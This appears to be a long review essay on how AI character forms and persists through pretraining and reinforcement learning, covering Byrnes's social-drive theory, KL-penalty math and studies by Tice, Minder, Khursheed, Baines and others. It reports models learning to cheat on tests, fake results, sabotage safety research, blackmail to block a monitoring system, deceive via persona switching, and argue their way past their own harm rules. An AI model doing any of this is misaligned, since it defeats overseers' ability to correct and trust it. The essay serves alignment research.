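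Other theories of human morality would lead to different designs. Many psychologists and philosophers think that people have mental machinery dedicated to norms, which Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes as a set of mechanisms for learning the local rules, obeying them and punishing those who don't. If this machinery motivates people by itself, an agent with only sympathy and approval would lack something important. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert says that care evolved so that parents would notice and respond to their infants' distress, and that other social behaviour later came to use the same mechanisms. On that view, human kindness may depend partly on reactions to helpless infants, and those reactions would make little sense in an agent that never raises any.

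People therefore show that learning from experience is compatible with decency, but not which parts of the brain an engineer would need to copy. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He thinks these neurons form two groups that inhibit each other, because hunger and fullness work that way, and he wants detailed maps of the brain's wiring to test his ideas. His ideas are also still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post on human relations, saying he had made so much progress since writing it that hardly any of the post was still worth reading.

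### Cruelty, loyalty and punishment

Human drives have also produced massacres and slavery, and Byrnes's theory explains some of this. Two of his four rewards make it pleasant to hurt enemies, and sympathy gives people a motive to see victims as less than human. The drive for approval makes matters worse in a cruel society. Byrnes estimates that up to about 99 per cent of people will proudly adopt a norm and help to enforce it, whatever the norm is. The drive that makes most judges honest in one country could therefore make most guards brutal where brutality is the norm.

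Designers could respond by choosing which drives to copy. They could include sympathy and approval and leave out everything that depends on treating someone as an enemy. They could also make the agent regard everyone as a friend, something humans faced no evolutionary pressure to do.

A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that approval explains why people follow norms but not why anyone began to punish others for breaking them. Byrnes suggested that punishment starts with hostility. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain comes to see Beth as slightly more of an enemy and Alice gets angry. Once everybody has seen this pattern often enough, getting angry at liars becomes a way to show how much one values honesty. If Byrnes is right, an agent without hostility might follow norms but have little urge to defend them.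 That may be acceptable, or even preferable, in an agent that serves people, but it would matter more if many agents had to prevent each other from cheating.

The friend-or-enemy switch may also be too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* cited a survey in which 65 per cent of people said they would save a surrendering enemy, and noted that people can feel compassion for an injured opponent they still want to defeat. Byrnes's model allows for quick changes, since a person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on which things about him we pay attention to. But this makes it hard to say what observation would count against the switch, at least until someone finds the neurons responsible for it.

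### Human drives in a more capable agent

Even the drives that designers want could have bad effects in an agent with more power than any person. Byrnes argues that sympathy by itself favours putting antidepressants in unhappy people's drinks, or plugging them into a machine that provides pleasant experiences, even without their consent. Most people feel a much stronger pull against doing such things, which he attributes to the drive for approval. The balance between the two drives was good enough for creatures of limited power who lived among their equals, but nobody knows whether it would hold in a far more powerful agent.

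Approval has its own weaknesses. Someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow has an ordinary goal about the future, and lying may be the best way to achieve it. Pride is safer because it rewards what a person is doing and thinking now, but it depends on whose approval the person imagines. One reader reported deliberately replacing their imagined audience with a fictional character they chose. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and stopped grieving for people they had loved. This is one person's account of their own mind, but an AI that could edit itself might make the same change much more thoroughly.

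Approval also does little to make a character permanent. Byrnes says that people usually accept changes in their values, and sometimes welcome them, as long as the people they admire would approve. An agent with this attitude might let its developers correct it, whereas an ordinary RL agent would have a reason to resist. But it could also become less honest if it came to admire dishonest people, so it might do badly on the test of whether a trait persists through further training. Designers may face a tradeoff, because making an agent's good values harder to change could also make its bad values harder to correct.

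### Whether safe AI needs human motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe. An AI with quite strange motives could still be safe if it reliably declined to deceive people or seize power in the situations it actually faced. This is a much lower standard than requiring it to have a human conscience.

Byrnes once sketched a motive of roughly this kind in a proposal that he reprints in *Reward Function Design*. An agent that wants to make paperclips would judge each plan by how well it fits the idea of a universe with lots of paperclips and how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. It would then choose a plan that did well on both. Humans have to remain in control throughout, because an agent that only wanted them to end up in control could overpower them now and release them later. Dropping human-like motives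 in this way doesn't remove the hardest technical problem in Byrnes's own approach. The scheme still depends on the agent's own concept of human control, so designers would have to find or teach that concept and prevent the agent from twisting it.

Another reader was more optimistic, saying that developers already seem able to build sophisticated systems that don't ruthlessly maximise anything. Byrnes replied that this depends on where an AI gets its abilities. It can imitate people or rely on knowledge that human designers put in, but he thinks neither will take it far beyond what people already know. The remaining option is to search for whatever actions achieve a goal, as AlphaZero does, and he expects this to produce ruthlessness unless something in the reward prevents it. The argument applies most directly to text-free agents, which have nobody to imitate.

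Byrnes does not claim to have a working plan. He said he had "strong concerns" that approval wouldn't work as a safe motive for a highly capable AI, though no proof that it couldn't. He says that nobody knows how to write such a reward, that an AI would not grow up at human speed in a human society as children do, and that companies might not use the reward even if it worked. He also says that a suitable reward function may not exist, which he thinks would be worth knowing.

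He sees signs of something like a desire for approval in existing AI systems. Language models often behave as if they cared what people thought of them, and he thinks this is because they learned to imitate people who do.

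## Keeping language pretraining as the starting point

Language models learned to imitate a conscience fairly well before anyone knew which brain circuits produce a real one. People have written a great deal about how they treat each other, and a model trained on enough of this writing can predict what an honest shopkeeper would do when a customer overpays. Developers who keep language pretraining can therefore pick an honest character from the many the model has already learned, instead of constructing one out of rewards, but they then have to preserve it while the agent learns to act.

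Today's assistants already depend on language pretraining, so this approach has a longer record than the others. Developers can retain the influence of text by starting RL from a language model and penalizing the agent for diverging from that model. They can also put better characters into the pretraining text, or keep mixing earlier training data into later training.

### Why later training might leave a character in place

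Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect RL to work with the characters that a model learned in pretraining. One is that RL may mostly bring out what the model can already do. For example, a pretrained model can write good code but often writes mediocre code, because much of the code it has read is mediocre. Post-training makes the good code more likely. If RL does little more than this, the finished agent and its characters are still largely products of pretraining. The evidence they cite is mixed. Language models in a study by Guo and colleagues struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models in a study by Donoway and colleagues seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

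Marks and colleagues' other reason is that reusing a character is easier than developing a new way to pursue goals. When RL rewards a pretrained model for helping users, a modest adjustment to a helpful character the model can already simulate is enough, and they expect training to tend to produce that adjustment. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of producing a new limb for each.

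This argument works best when the agent's task is something a person in a story might do, such as answering questions or running a shop. Sending electric currents to a warehouse robot's joints is not that kind of task, so a robot that started from a language model might learn to do it using internal mechanisms unrelated to any character.

### The KL penalty

Even if training prefers small adjustments, enough reward can still move a model a long way from where it started. A KL penalty makes the model pay for the distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity that such training maximises as

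$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is an output, $r(x)$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before RL and $\pi$ is the model during RL. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of it. Without the penalty, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however strange that output was under the original model. With the penalty, the best policy is

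$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule for updating a belief. The original model supplies the prior, which is the belief held before the evidence arrives, and the reward takes the place of the evidence.

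*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula when the reward comes from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct rather than from human opinion. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole sequence of steps, so $x$ can be a week's work as well as a sentence.

Suppose an agent can run a test properly or fake the result. The original model fakes the result once in 1,000 tries, and faking earns 1 point more than honest work. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of faking by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the agent fakes 0.7 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the agent fakes about 96 per cent of the time.

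| β | Odds of faking multiplied by | Final rate if the model started at 1 in 1,000 | Final rate if it started at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The result changes so sharply because faking is worthwhile only when the reward it adds exceeds the penalty. Going from 0.1 to 96 per cent faking gains the agent about 0.96 points of reward per task. The penalty for that increase is 0.64 points at β = 0.1, which is less than the gain, but it would be 3.2 points at β = 0.5.

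The prior therefore slows a change that the reward favours, but does not prevent it. If the model originally faked its work once in 1,000 times, then at β = 0.1 faking becomes as likely as honest work once it earns an extra 0.69 points. If the model originally faked once in a million times, faking has to earn an extra 1.38 points. Making faking a thousand times rarer at the start thus only doubles the extra reward needed to make it as likely as honest work. An act with a prior probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a language model gives almost no output a probability that low.

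In practice a good prior may protect an agent better than the formula suggests, because the formula describes where training ends if it runs to completion. RL can only reinforce what the agent tries. Over 10,000 tasks, an agent that fakes one result in 1,000 will fake about ten and earn the extra reward for each. An agent that fakes one in a million will probably fake none, so RL will have no faking to reinforce. But an agent that keeps learning for years, as Sutton wants, will have many more chances to fake a result and be rewarded for it.

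According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often has little advantage over stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. At the same distance, models trained with the penalty earned more of the reward that training measured, but did no better at what the designers wanted. A company can easily stop early if it trains an assistant and then releases it, but not if it wants an agent to keep learning.

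### Putting better characters into the text

How well a penalty for diverging from the original model works depends on how good that model is, and human writing contains many bad examples, especially of AI. Marks and colleagues started a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, saying that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips. They find it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, and think the goal came from stories about AI.

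*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such text matters by comparing four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The standard training data was 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. One model trained on this data unchanged, and another trained on a version with most of the discussion of AI removed. The remaining two trained on the standard data plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. For one of these models, the invented documents described AI systems behaving badly, and for the other, they described AI systems that faced a serious temptation and behaved well. The documents took many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

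The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor follow the official specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect carried over.

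| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. A model trained without text about AI in tempting situations may not learn how a good AI would act in them. The advantage remained after ordinary post-training, in which all four models learned from sample conversations and from comparisons between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI then made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The drawback was that average performance on seven tests of ability fell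 by 2 to 4 percentage points.

After post-training, the model whose earlier training included extra documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help later training identify and suppress it.

This is good evidence that text can shape a model's character, but choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, and their post-training included no RL on tasks with checkable answers. Their results therefore don't show how well the effect persists under such RL, which is what matters most for an agent that learns mainly from experience.

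### Values from the first token

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want to rebuild all of pretraining around character. They liken the usual practice of adding values after a model has most of its abilities to putting lipstick on a pig. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I", and it would reflect the developers' chosen values from the first token. The model would read that "I" am sitting down with *Moby Dick* today, rather than the bare text of the novel. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The "I" would take part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative, and would meet simple definitions of honesty long before hard cases in journalism or medicine.

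Aydin and colleagues hope that this would make it very hard to remove a model's values while keeping its knowledge and skills. They admit that developers would have to choose the values before training began, and that companies looking for a neutral model to adapt for many products might not want one with a strong character. Existing language models would also have to do the rewriting, because there is far too much text for people to rewrite. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

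Three of the same people later helped test a simpler version. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) left most of the text alone but inserted first-person reflections into about a tenth of the documents. The reflections averaged about 53 tokens, and each responded to the passage before it in light of a constitution. The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, including the reflections throughout pretraining for some models and adding the same reflections only near the end for others.

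On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, models trained on the reflections from the beginning chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only late. The early group gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the late group favoured learning and creativity. With smaller models and a fifth as much text, starting early reduced risky choices by only about 4 points. This suggests that the benefit may grow with scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Models trained on the reflections late resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, as well as the early group or better.

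Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from an early start. Models trained on the good documents throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 per cent for models given them only in the last 1 per cent of training. The two experiments used different kinds of text and different tests, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Reflections written in the assistant's own voice may need more training time to have an effect than stories about other AIs. Developers will hope that Tice and colleagues are right about timing, because adding documents to an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one.

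Even a character learned from the start of pretraining depends on later training. Minder and colleagues found that the improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only if the post-training conversations were written in the same voice as the reflections. With ordinary conversations, the model apparently didn't connect the assistant role it was learning with the character from pretraining.

### Mixing old material back in

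Developers can also help a model retain what it learned earlier by mixing some of the old material into each new round of training. Researchers call this replay and often use it to stop networks from forgetting old skills.

Minder and colleagues tried it on their finished models, using 60,000 chemistry examples that had nothing to do with values. The models that had been trained on the reflections early still had the best values, but all of the models got worse. On one test of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety examples, equal to 5 per cent of the number of chemistry examples, the rate fell back to about 2 per cent and the models' values largely recovered.

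*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a harder test than chemistry lessons, which don't reward bad behaviour. Small networks first learned from people how to behave, then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. Without replay, their rate of violations rose from below 0.7 per cent to 99.9 per cent. At every learning rate tested, it passed 99 per cent before the networks had met each situation more than five times. Networks that replayed all of their earlier training could keep the rate at 0.01 per cent or less. But replay also preserves any faults in what the earlier material taught, and in another version of the test, a network with full replay still broke the rules about 12 per cent of the time in some situations.

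Full replay is realistic for a small network but would take a great deal of compute for a large agent with years of experience. Replaying a small sample takes little compute, but the much larger number of new rewards can then outweigh the old lessons. Either approach also conflicts with the plans of Oak Lab, whose founders want agents that learn without storing or replaying data.

### What heavy RL does to a character

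Marks and colleagues had the impression that personas did not weaken during 2025, but they did not measure this. They expect that a massive increase in RL would give models more opportunity to develop goals and ways of pursuing them that belong to no persona. They think this could happen if agents had to do things that no character in a text does, such as interpreting genomic data or directly running machinery in hundreds of factories. Each generation of assistants also leaves behind a great deal of writing about itself, which may counteract this effect by giving the next generation a clearer idea of what an AI assistant is like.

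A model could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users talking for as long as possible. It might learn to switch between characters until it found one the user liked. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even though none of the characters wanted that.

They give a similar example of deception. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever somebody asks about the Olympics. Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know, so the model would deceive the user even though neither character had lied, and testing each character's honesty would not reveal the problem.

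There are already signs that post-training affects more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide which task to set, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version usually gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences had somehow influenced text in another person's voice. The underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have affected everything it wrote. Marks and colleagues do not think that observations like this one show which explanation is correct.

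Others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expect RL to distort the character that a model starts with. The KL formula shows how this could happen gradually. A scrupulous researcher will sometimes report that an experiment failed when a slightly less scrupulous one would find a way to call it a success. If calling it a success earns more reward, training will shift the agent towards that, and may shift it again the next time. The agent could still sound scrupulous after its conduct had changed.

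Baines and colleagues saw such a split between talk and conduct in their invented trading port. They trained a model on documents about the port's charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When charter and price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed so that the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The new model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In ordinary conversation, though, both models showed about the same knowledge of the charter and support for it.

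RL also weakened the effect of the documents when the reward didn't oppose the charter. In a comparison on another model, the documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers then trained the model on examples, but by only 8 points when they used RL on the same ambiguous choices and the model answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

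OpenAI got a similar result at a more realistic scale. It trained a model similar to its o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents, before the RL that teaches such a model to reason. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the RL. This is reassuring, but the effect of documents about well-behaved AI might disappear too.

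These results favour Kokotajlo's side of the argument, but not decisively. An invented charter, or even a few billion tokens of stories about AI, is a thin basis for a character compared with everything people have written about honesty, so ordinary honesty might last much longer. But Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already spend about as much computing power on RL as on pretraining, and they list survival under RL as an open problem for their own method.

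### When one rewarded vice spreads

A model learns links between traits from human text, and these links can spread vices as well as beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that their RL on beneficial traits produced broad improvements, which held up when people tried to undermine them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed this with reward hacking. They used RL to train models on coding tasks the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. These models learned to cheat through trial and error because cheating was rewarded, whereas in the first experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers gave models bad code to copy.

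Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They collected 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct solutions would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into its code. The prompt hinted at these tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

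The researchers then measured misconduct in settings unrelated to programming. In one, the model could blackmail somebody to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could get its role expanded by inventing a legal violation and blaming a human colleague. On a combined score where higher is worse, separate runs of the cheating model scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above models that had not learned to cheat.

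The remedy is to tell the model during training that the behaviour is permitted. Jose and Stastny repeated the RL but told the model in the prompt that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it misbehaved only about as much as models that had never learned to cheat. This is inoculation prompting again, which MacDiarmid and colleagues found the most reliable of the remedies they tried. It doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues also tried to reproduce the result and found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

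The method also requires developers to know in advance where cheating will be rewarded, so that they can put the permission in the right prompts. If they know that, they can often repair the tests instead, and Jose and Stastny found that models trained on repaired versions of the tasks didn't develop the wider misconduct. An agent that learns from the open world will find shortcuts that developers didn't anticipate.

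Jose and Stastny therefore tried to protect a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view. It described reward hacking favourably, defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once RL had taught it to cheat, it behaved even worse than the model not trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

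Similar documents worked well when they created a new association. After training on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also adopted those views. It therefore seems easier to add an association than to break one that runs through human writing. Tice and colleagues similarly found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Pretraining is attractive as an anchor because its effects persist, but so do associations that developers would like to remove.

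### Whether human text limits discovery

Silver and Sutton have nearly the opposite worry, that human data constrains an agent so much that it never finds anything people haven't already thought of. The KL formula can quantify this constraint. Suppose a science agent could try an unusual kind of experiment that its original model would propose once in a million times, and that it earns 1 point more than the usual kind. With β at 0.5, the agent will still choose the unusual experiment only about seven times in a million, but with β at 0.1, it will do so about 2 per cent of the time.

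At that second setting, the agent in the earlier example faked 96 per cent of its results. The penalty doesn't separate discoveries from vices, because both are improbable acts that earn more reward. Human writing describes a great deal of cheating and, by definition, no undiscovered methods, so if a developer gradually lowers β to let an agent explore, cheating is likely to become common before discoveries do.

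A developer could penalize some kinds of change more than others. The penalty might be large when the agent departs from decent human behaviour in dealing with people, and very small when it tries an odd experiment. This would work well for developing a new alloy. It would be harder for designing a new drug trial, where the clever part of the design might be what it conceals from the volunteers, and somebody would have to decide which penalty applied.

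Staying close to human behaviour doesn't always weaken an agent much, as agents trained this way for the negotiation game Diplomacy suggest. Starting from human data doesn't rule out discovery either, since AlphaProof started from human proofs and went on to generate many more of its own. But a proof checker accepts no false proofs, so AlphaProof could move any distance from its human examples without learning to cheat. Few rewards in a school, a hospital or a company would be as hard to earn by cheating.

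## Does trained character survive rewards that work against it?

Researchers disagree about what happens when a reward conflicts with a model's existing character. Some expect character learned early to shape everything the model learns later. Tice and colleagues cite a finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour, an effect known as alignment elasticity. Pretraining usually uses most of the compute and data, so Tice and colleagues think tendencies from that stage may be hard to overwrite.

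Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument about RL. As harry summarises it in *harry s shortform*, training usually gives an agent some values early on, and the agent then has no incentive to abandon them, even if it knows that other behaviour would get more reward. A coding agent that learned early to like making programs work would have no reason to start cheating on tests just because cheating is rewarded more.

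Others expect the reward to override trained character. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses partly invented figures to explain why today's language models are mostly decent. An untrained model might write a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, a factor of $10^{47}$, and all later training raises it to 30 per cent, a factor of only 300. As long as the proportions are roughly like this, a model gets its competence mainly from imitating people, and it picks up human decency in the process.

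Byrnes expects this to change as developers do more RL that rewards success by any means. He thinks this kind of RL increases the share of a model's nice behaviour that would turn into treachery given a good opportunity. Developers can limit the damage by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can prevent it entirely. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that because RL can now use as much compute as pretraining or more, on very different data, a character that developers selected earlier may drift in ways that are hard to predict.

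Turner's argument is about what an agent has reason to do, but training can change an agent even when it has no reason to change. If the coding agent cheats even occasionally, the reward makes it more likely to cheat next time. Whether its character survives therefore depends largely on whether it ever tries the rewarded behaviour, and on how fast its habits change once it does.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

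Khursheed and colleagues tested this with the character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b from their experiment on constitutions. The original model already refused plainly worded harmful requests. The constitutions for the trained versions included instructions to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation, along with the preferences about cheese and America.

All three constitutions said that a request's wording doesn't affect whether an answer does harm. One told the model to obey the rules simply because the constitution assigned them. It added that even compelling arguments for an exception were "addressed to the wrong party", because only OpenAI could change the rules.

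The researchers then used RL to teach the models to give harmful answers. They disguised harmful requests by rewriting them in one particular style, and trained on both the disguised and plain versions. A judge rewarded full, useful answers to the disguised requests, and the models lost reward for helping with the plain ones. A careless developer could create a similar reward by using a judge with a blind spot. The researchers then gave the models new requests in the same disguise and counted the seriously harmful answers.

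Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of the disguised requests. After 60 rounds, it gave them to 82 per cent. It still refused nearly all the plain requests, so it had learned a fairly precise exception for disguised ones. The character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the disguised requests after 60 rounds, but after 120 rounds they did so about as often as the original model.

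Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution helped somewhat. When the constitution judge scored some of the other prompts during this RL, the character-trained models gave seriously harmful answers to 65 per cent of disguised requests after 120 rounds. Models that do this so often are still not following a rule to avoid harm.

The delay may not have come from that rule. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without it, and the opposing reward took about as long to change that model's behaviour. Perhaps the remaining rules made the model more cautious in general, or perhaps any extra training of this kind would have slowed the change.

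The other opposing reward was for cheating at programming. The researchers trained the original model and two of the character-trained ones on coding tasks that they could pass by gaming the tests. They then evaluated the models on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so passing almost always meant cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on one set of these tasks. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, though their constitutions prohibited gaming evaluations.

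Mixing in the constitution didn't help here at all. About a quarter of each training step consisted of questions that the constitution judge scored. Some of these were about not gaming a metric, so the models earned reward for following that rule in conversation and for breaking it in code. On a second set of tasks, based on real software projects, the models had cheated about as often as the original model even before the opposing reward, so the character training hadn't produced the trait there.

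### What survived

The rewards damaged only part of the trained character. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks, such as composing a thank-you note for a grader that counts words like "grateful". Training in harmful answers made the original model lie more on an honesty test but barely affected the character-trained models' results. The character-trained models also mostly kept their taste in cheese under both rewards.

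The models' loyalty to America often did not survive, although neither reward opposed it. It also eroded after ordinary RL, and even when the judge was still rewarding models for following the constitution. In a simulated office where a model can do harm to get its way, every model behaved worse after learning to answer harmful requests, and slightly worse after learning to cheat. One model also lied more after RL on bug-fixing tasks that were not designed to reward cheating.

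The reasons in the constitutions made little difference. In one variant, where the constitution judge scored only the plain requests, the model with assigned rules gave fewer harmful answers than the other two, but this advantage didn't appear in other settings. Li and colleagues found that explaining rules makes a model less likely to reinterpret them, but they didn't then reward the model for breaking the rules.

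Khursheed and colleagues call their setup contrived. The disguise appeared in half of each batch of prompts, and every coding task allowed cheating. They also trained only a small set of parameters added to the network. A company's own training would probably contain far fewer opposing rewards, but even a few can matter. In the trading port that Baines and colleagues invented, conflicting examples in 2 per cent of the training set led a model to abandon its charter most of the time.

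Baines and colleagues also taught a model to put profit first, then gave it the same small share of examples that favoured the charter. The model had chosen the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time, and this fell to 46 per cent, so good and bad traits can both be fragile. When a tenth of the examples supported the charter and another tenth supported profit, both traits still weakened. Changing the examples generally had more effect than even a many-fold change in the number of documents about the charter.

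They then varied the price gap between the crew the charter called for and the cheapest crew. The model without conflicting examples followed the charter about as often at every gap they tried. After the conflicting examples, which showed the clerk taking the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter less as the gap grew. It had apparently learned to weigh the charter against price.

### Arguing around a rule

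After training to give harmful answers, the character-trained models still referred to their rules, but before 92 per cent of their harmful answers they wrote reasoning that the rules did not apply. In one case, the reasoning was that a crime without violence did not count as serious harm. In another, it was that the user only wanted an analysis. The original model wrote this kind of reasoning before 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Often it gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

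Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. The model with assigned rules did this about as often as the others, even though its constitution had a rule against entertaining arguments for exceptions. Reminding the models of the constitution, in their instructions or at the start of their reasoning, restored few of the refusals.

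RL can produce such arguments even if nobody rewards them directly. Character training had taught the models to consider the constitution before answering. Suppose a model attempts the same disguised harmful request several times and usually decides that the harm rule applies, but once decides that it doesn't. Only that attempt leads to a full answer and a high reward. RL then makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including its argument that the rule doesn't apply.

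Models may also learn a behaviour first and make excuses for it later. Khursheed and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened. Chua and colleagues trained models on malicious examples that contained no reasoning, then switched reasoning on. The models rationalised what they did. Howe and Carroll used RL to teach a model some behaviour, then showed the model a constitution that forbade it. That model also rationalised breaking the rules. In these cases, the excuses can't have caused the models to learn the behaviour.

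This limits how well a written constitution can keep a model's character stable. A model can remember every sentence of the constitution, and state its rules correctly when asked, yet gradually apply each one to fewer cases. Baines and colleagues saw much the same in their port, where models sometimes quoted the charter before breaking it. They also mention a model by Qi and colleagues that took destructive actions to get reward but was indistinguishable from an ordinary model in conversation.

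People can read motivated reasoning, which is an advantage over silent rule-breaking. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for models arguing their way out of following their rules and warn developers during training. But this benefit is not guaranteed. On one set of tasks in their coding experiment, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's.

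### Why other studies found more persistence

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward fifteen traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in realistic conversations about subjects including health, law and business. These conversations made up only 5 per cent of the training data. On 44 of 53 tests of good behaviour that the researchers had not built the training around, the resulting model did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary RL.

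The reward seems to have caused the improvement. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead produced no significant gain on any of the ten tests checked.

The researchers then trained the model on bad medical advice. On two tests of medical answers, scored from 0 to 1, the model with the trained traits lost 0.31 and 0.21 points, not much less than the 0.35 and 0.30 lost by a comparison model. The difference was much larger outside medicine. On a test of general misalignment, the model with the trained traits lost 0.08 points and the comparison model lost 0.36. On questions about the models' own goals and conduct, the losses were 0.07 and 0.46.

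Khursheed and colleagues describe that comparison as matched for compute, but in this test the comparison model had not been through RL at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might make good behaviour harder to undo. Another test did use a properly matched model, but it gave the models instructions instead of further training. When told to play a bad medical adviser, the matched model's average score on health questions fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the score of the model with the trained traits fell from 0.46 to 0.34. This is better evidence of a stable character, although an instruction changes a model only for one conversation.

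Khursheed and colleagues also cite Schoen and colleagues, who trained models not to scheme, meaning not to covertly pursue hidden aims. Further RL to improve the models' abilities weakened the effect of this training only slightly. Colognese and Ward, by contrast, rewarded cheating in models that had learned to favour cheating, oppose it or be neutral. Some of the models that opposed cheating learned to cheat anyway, and these engaged in more motivated reasoning.

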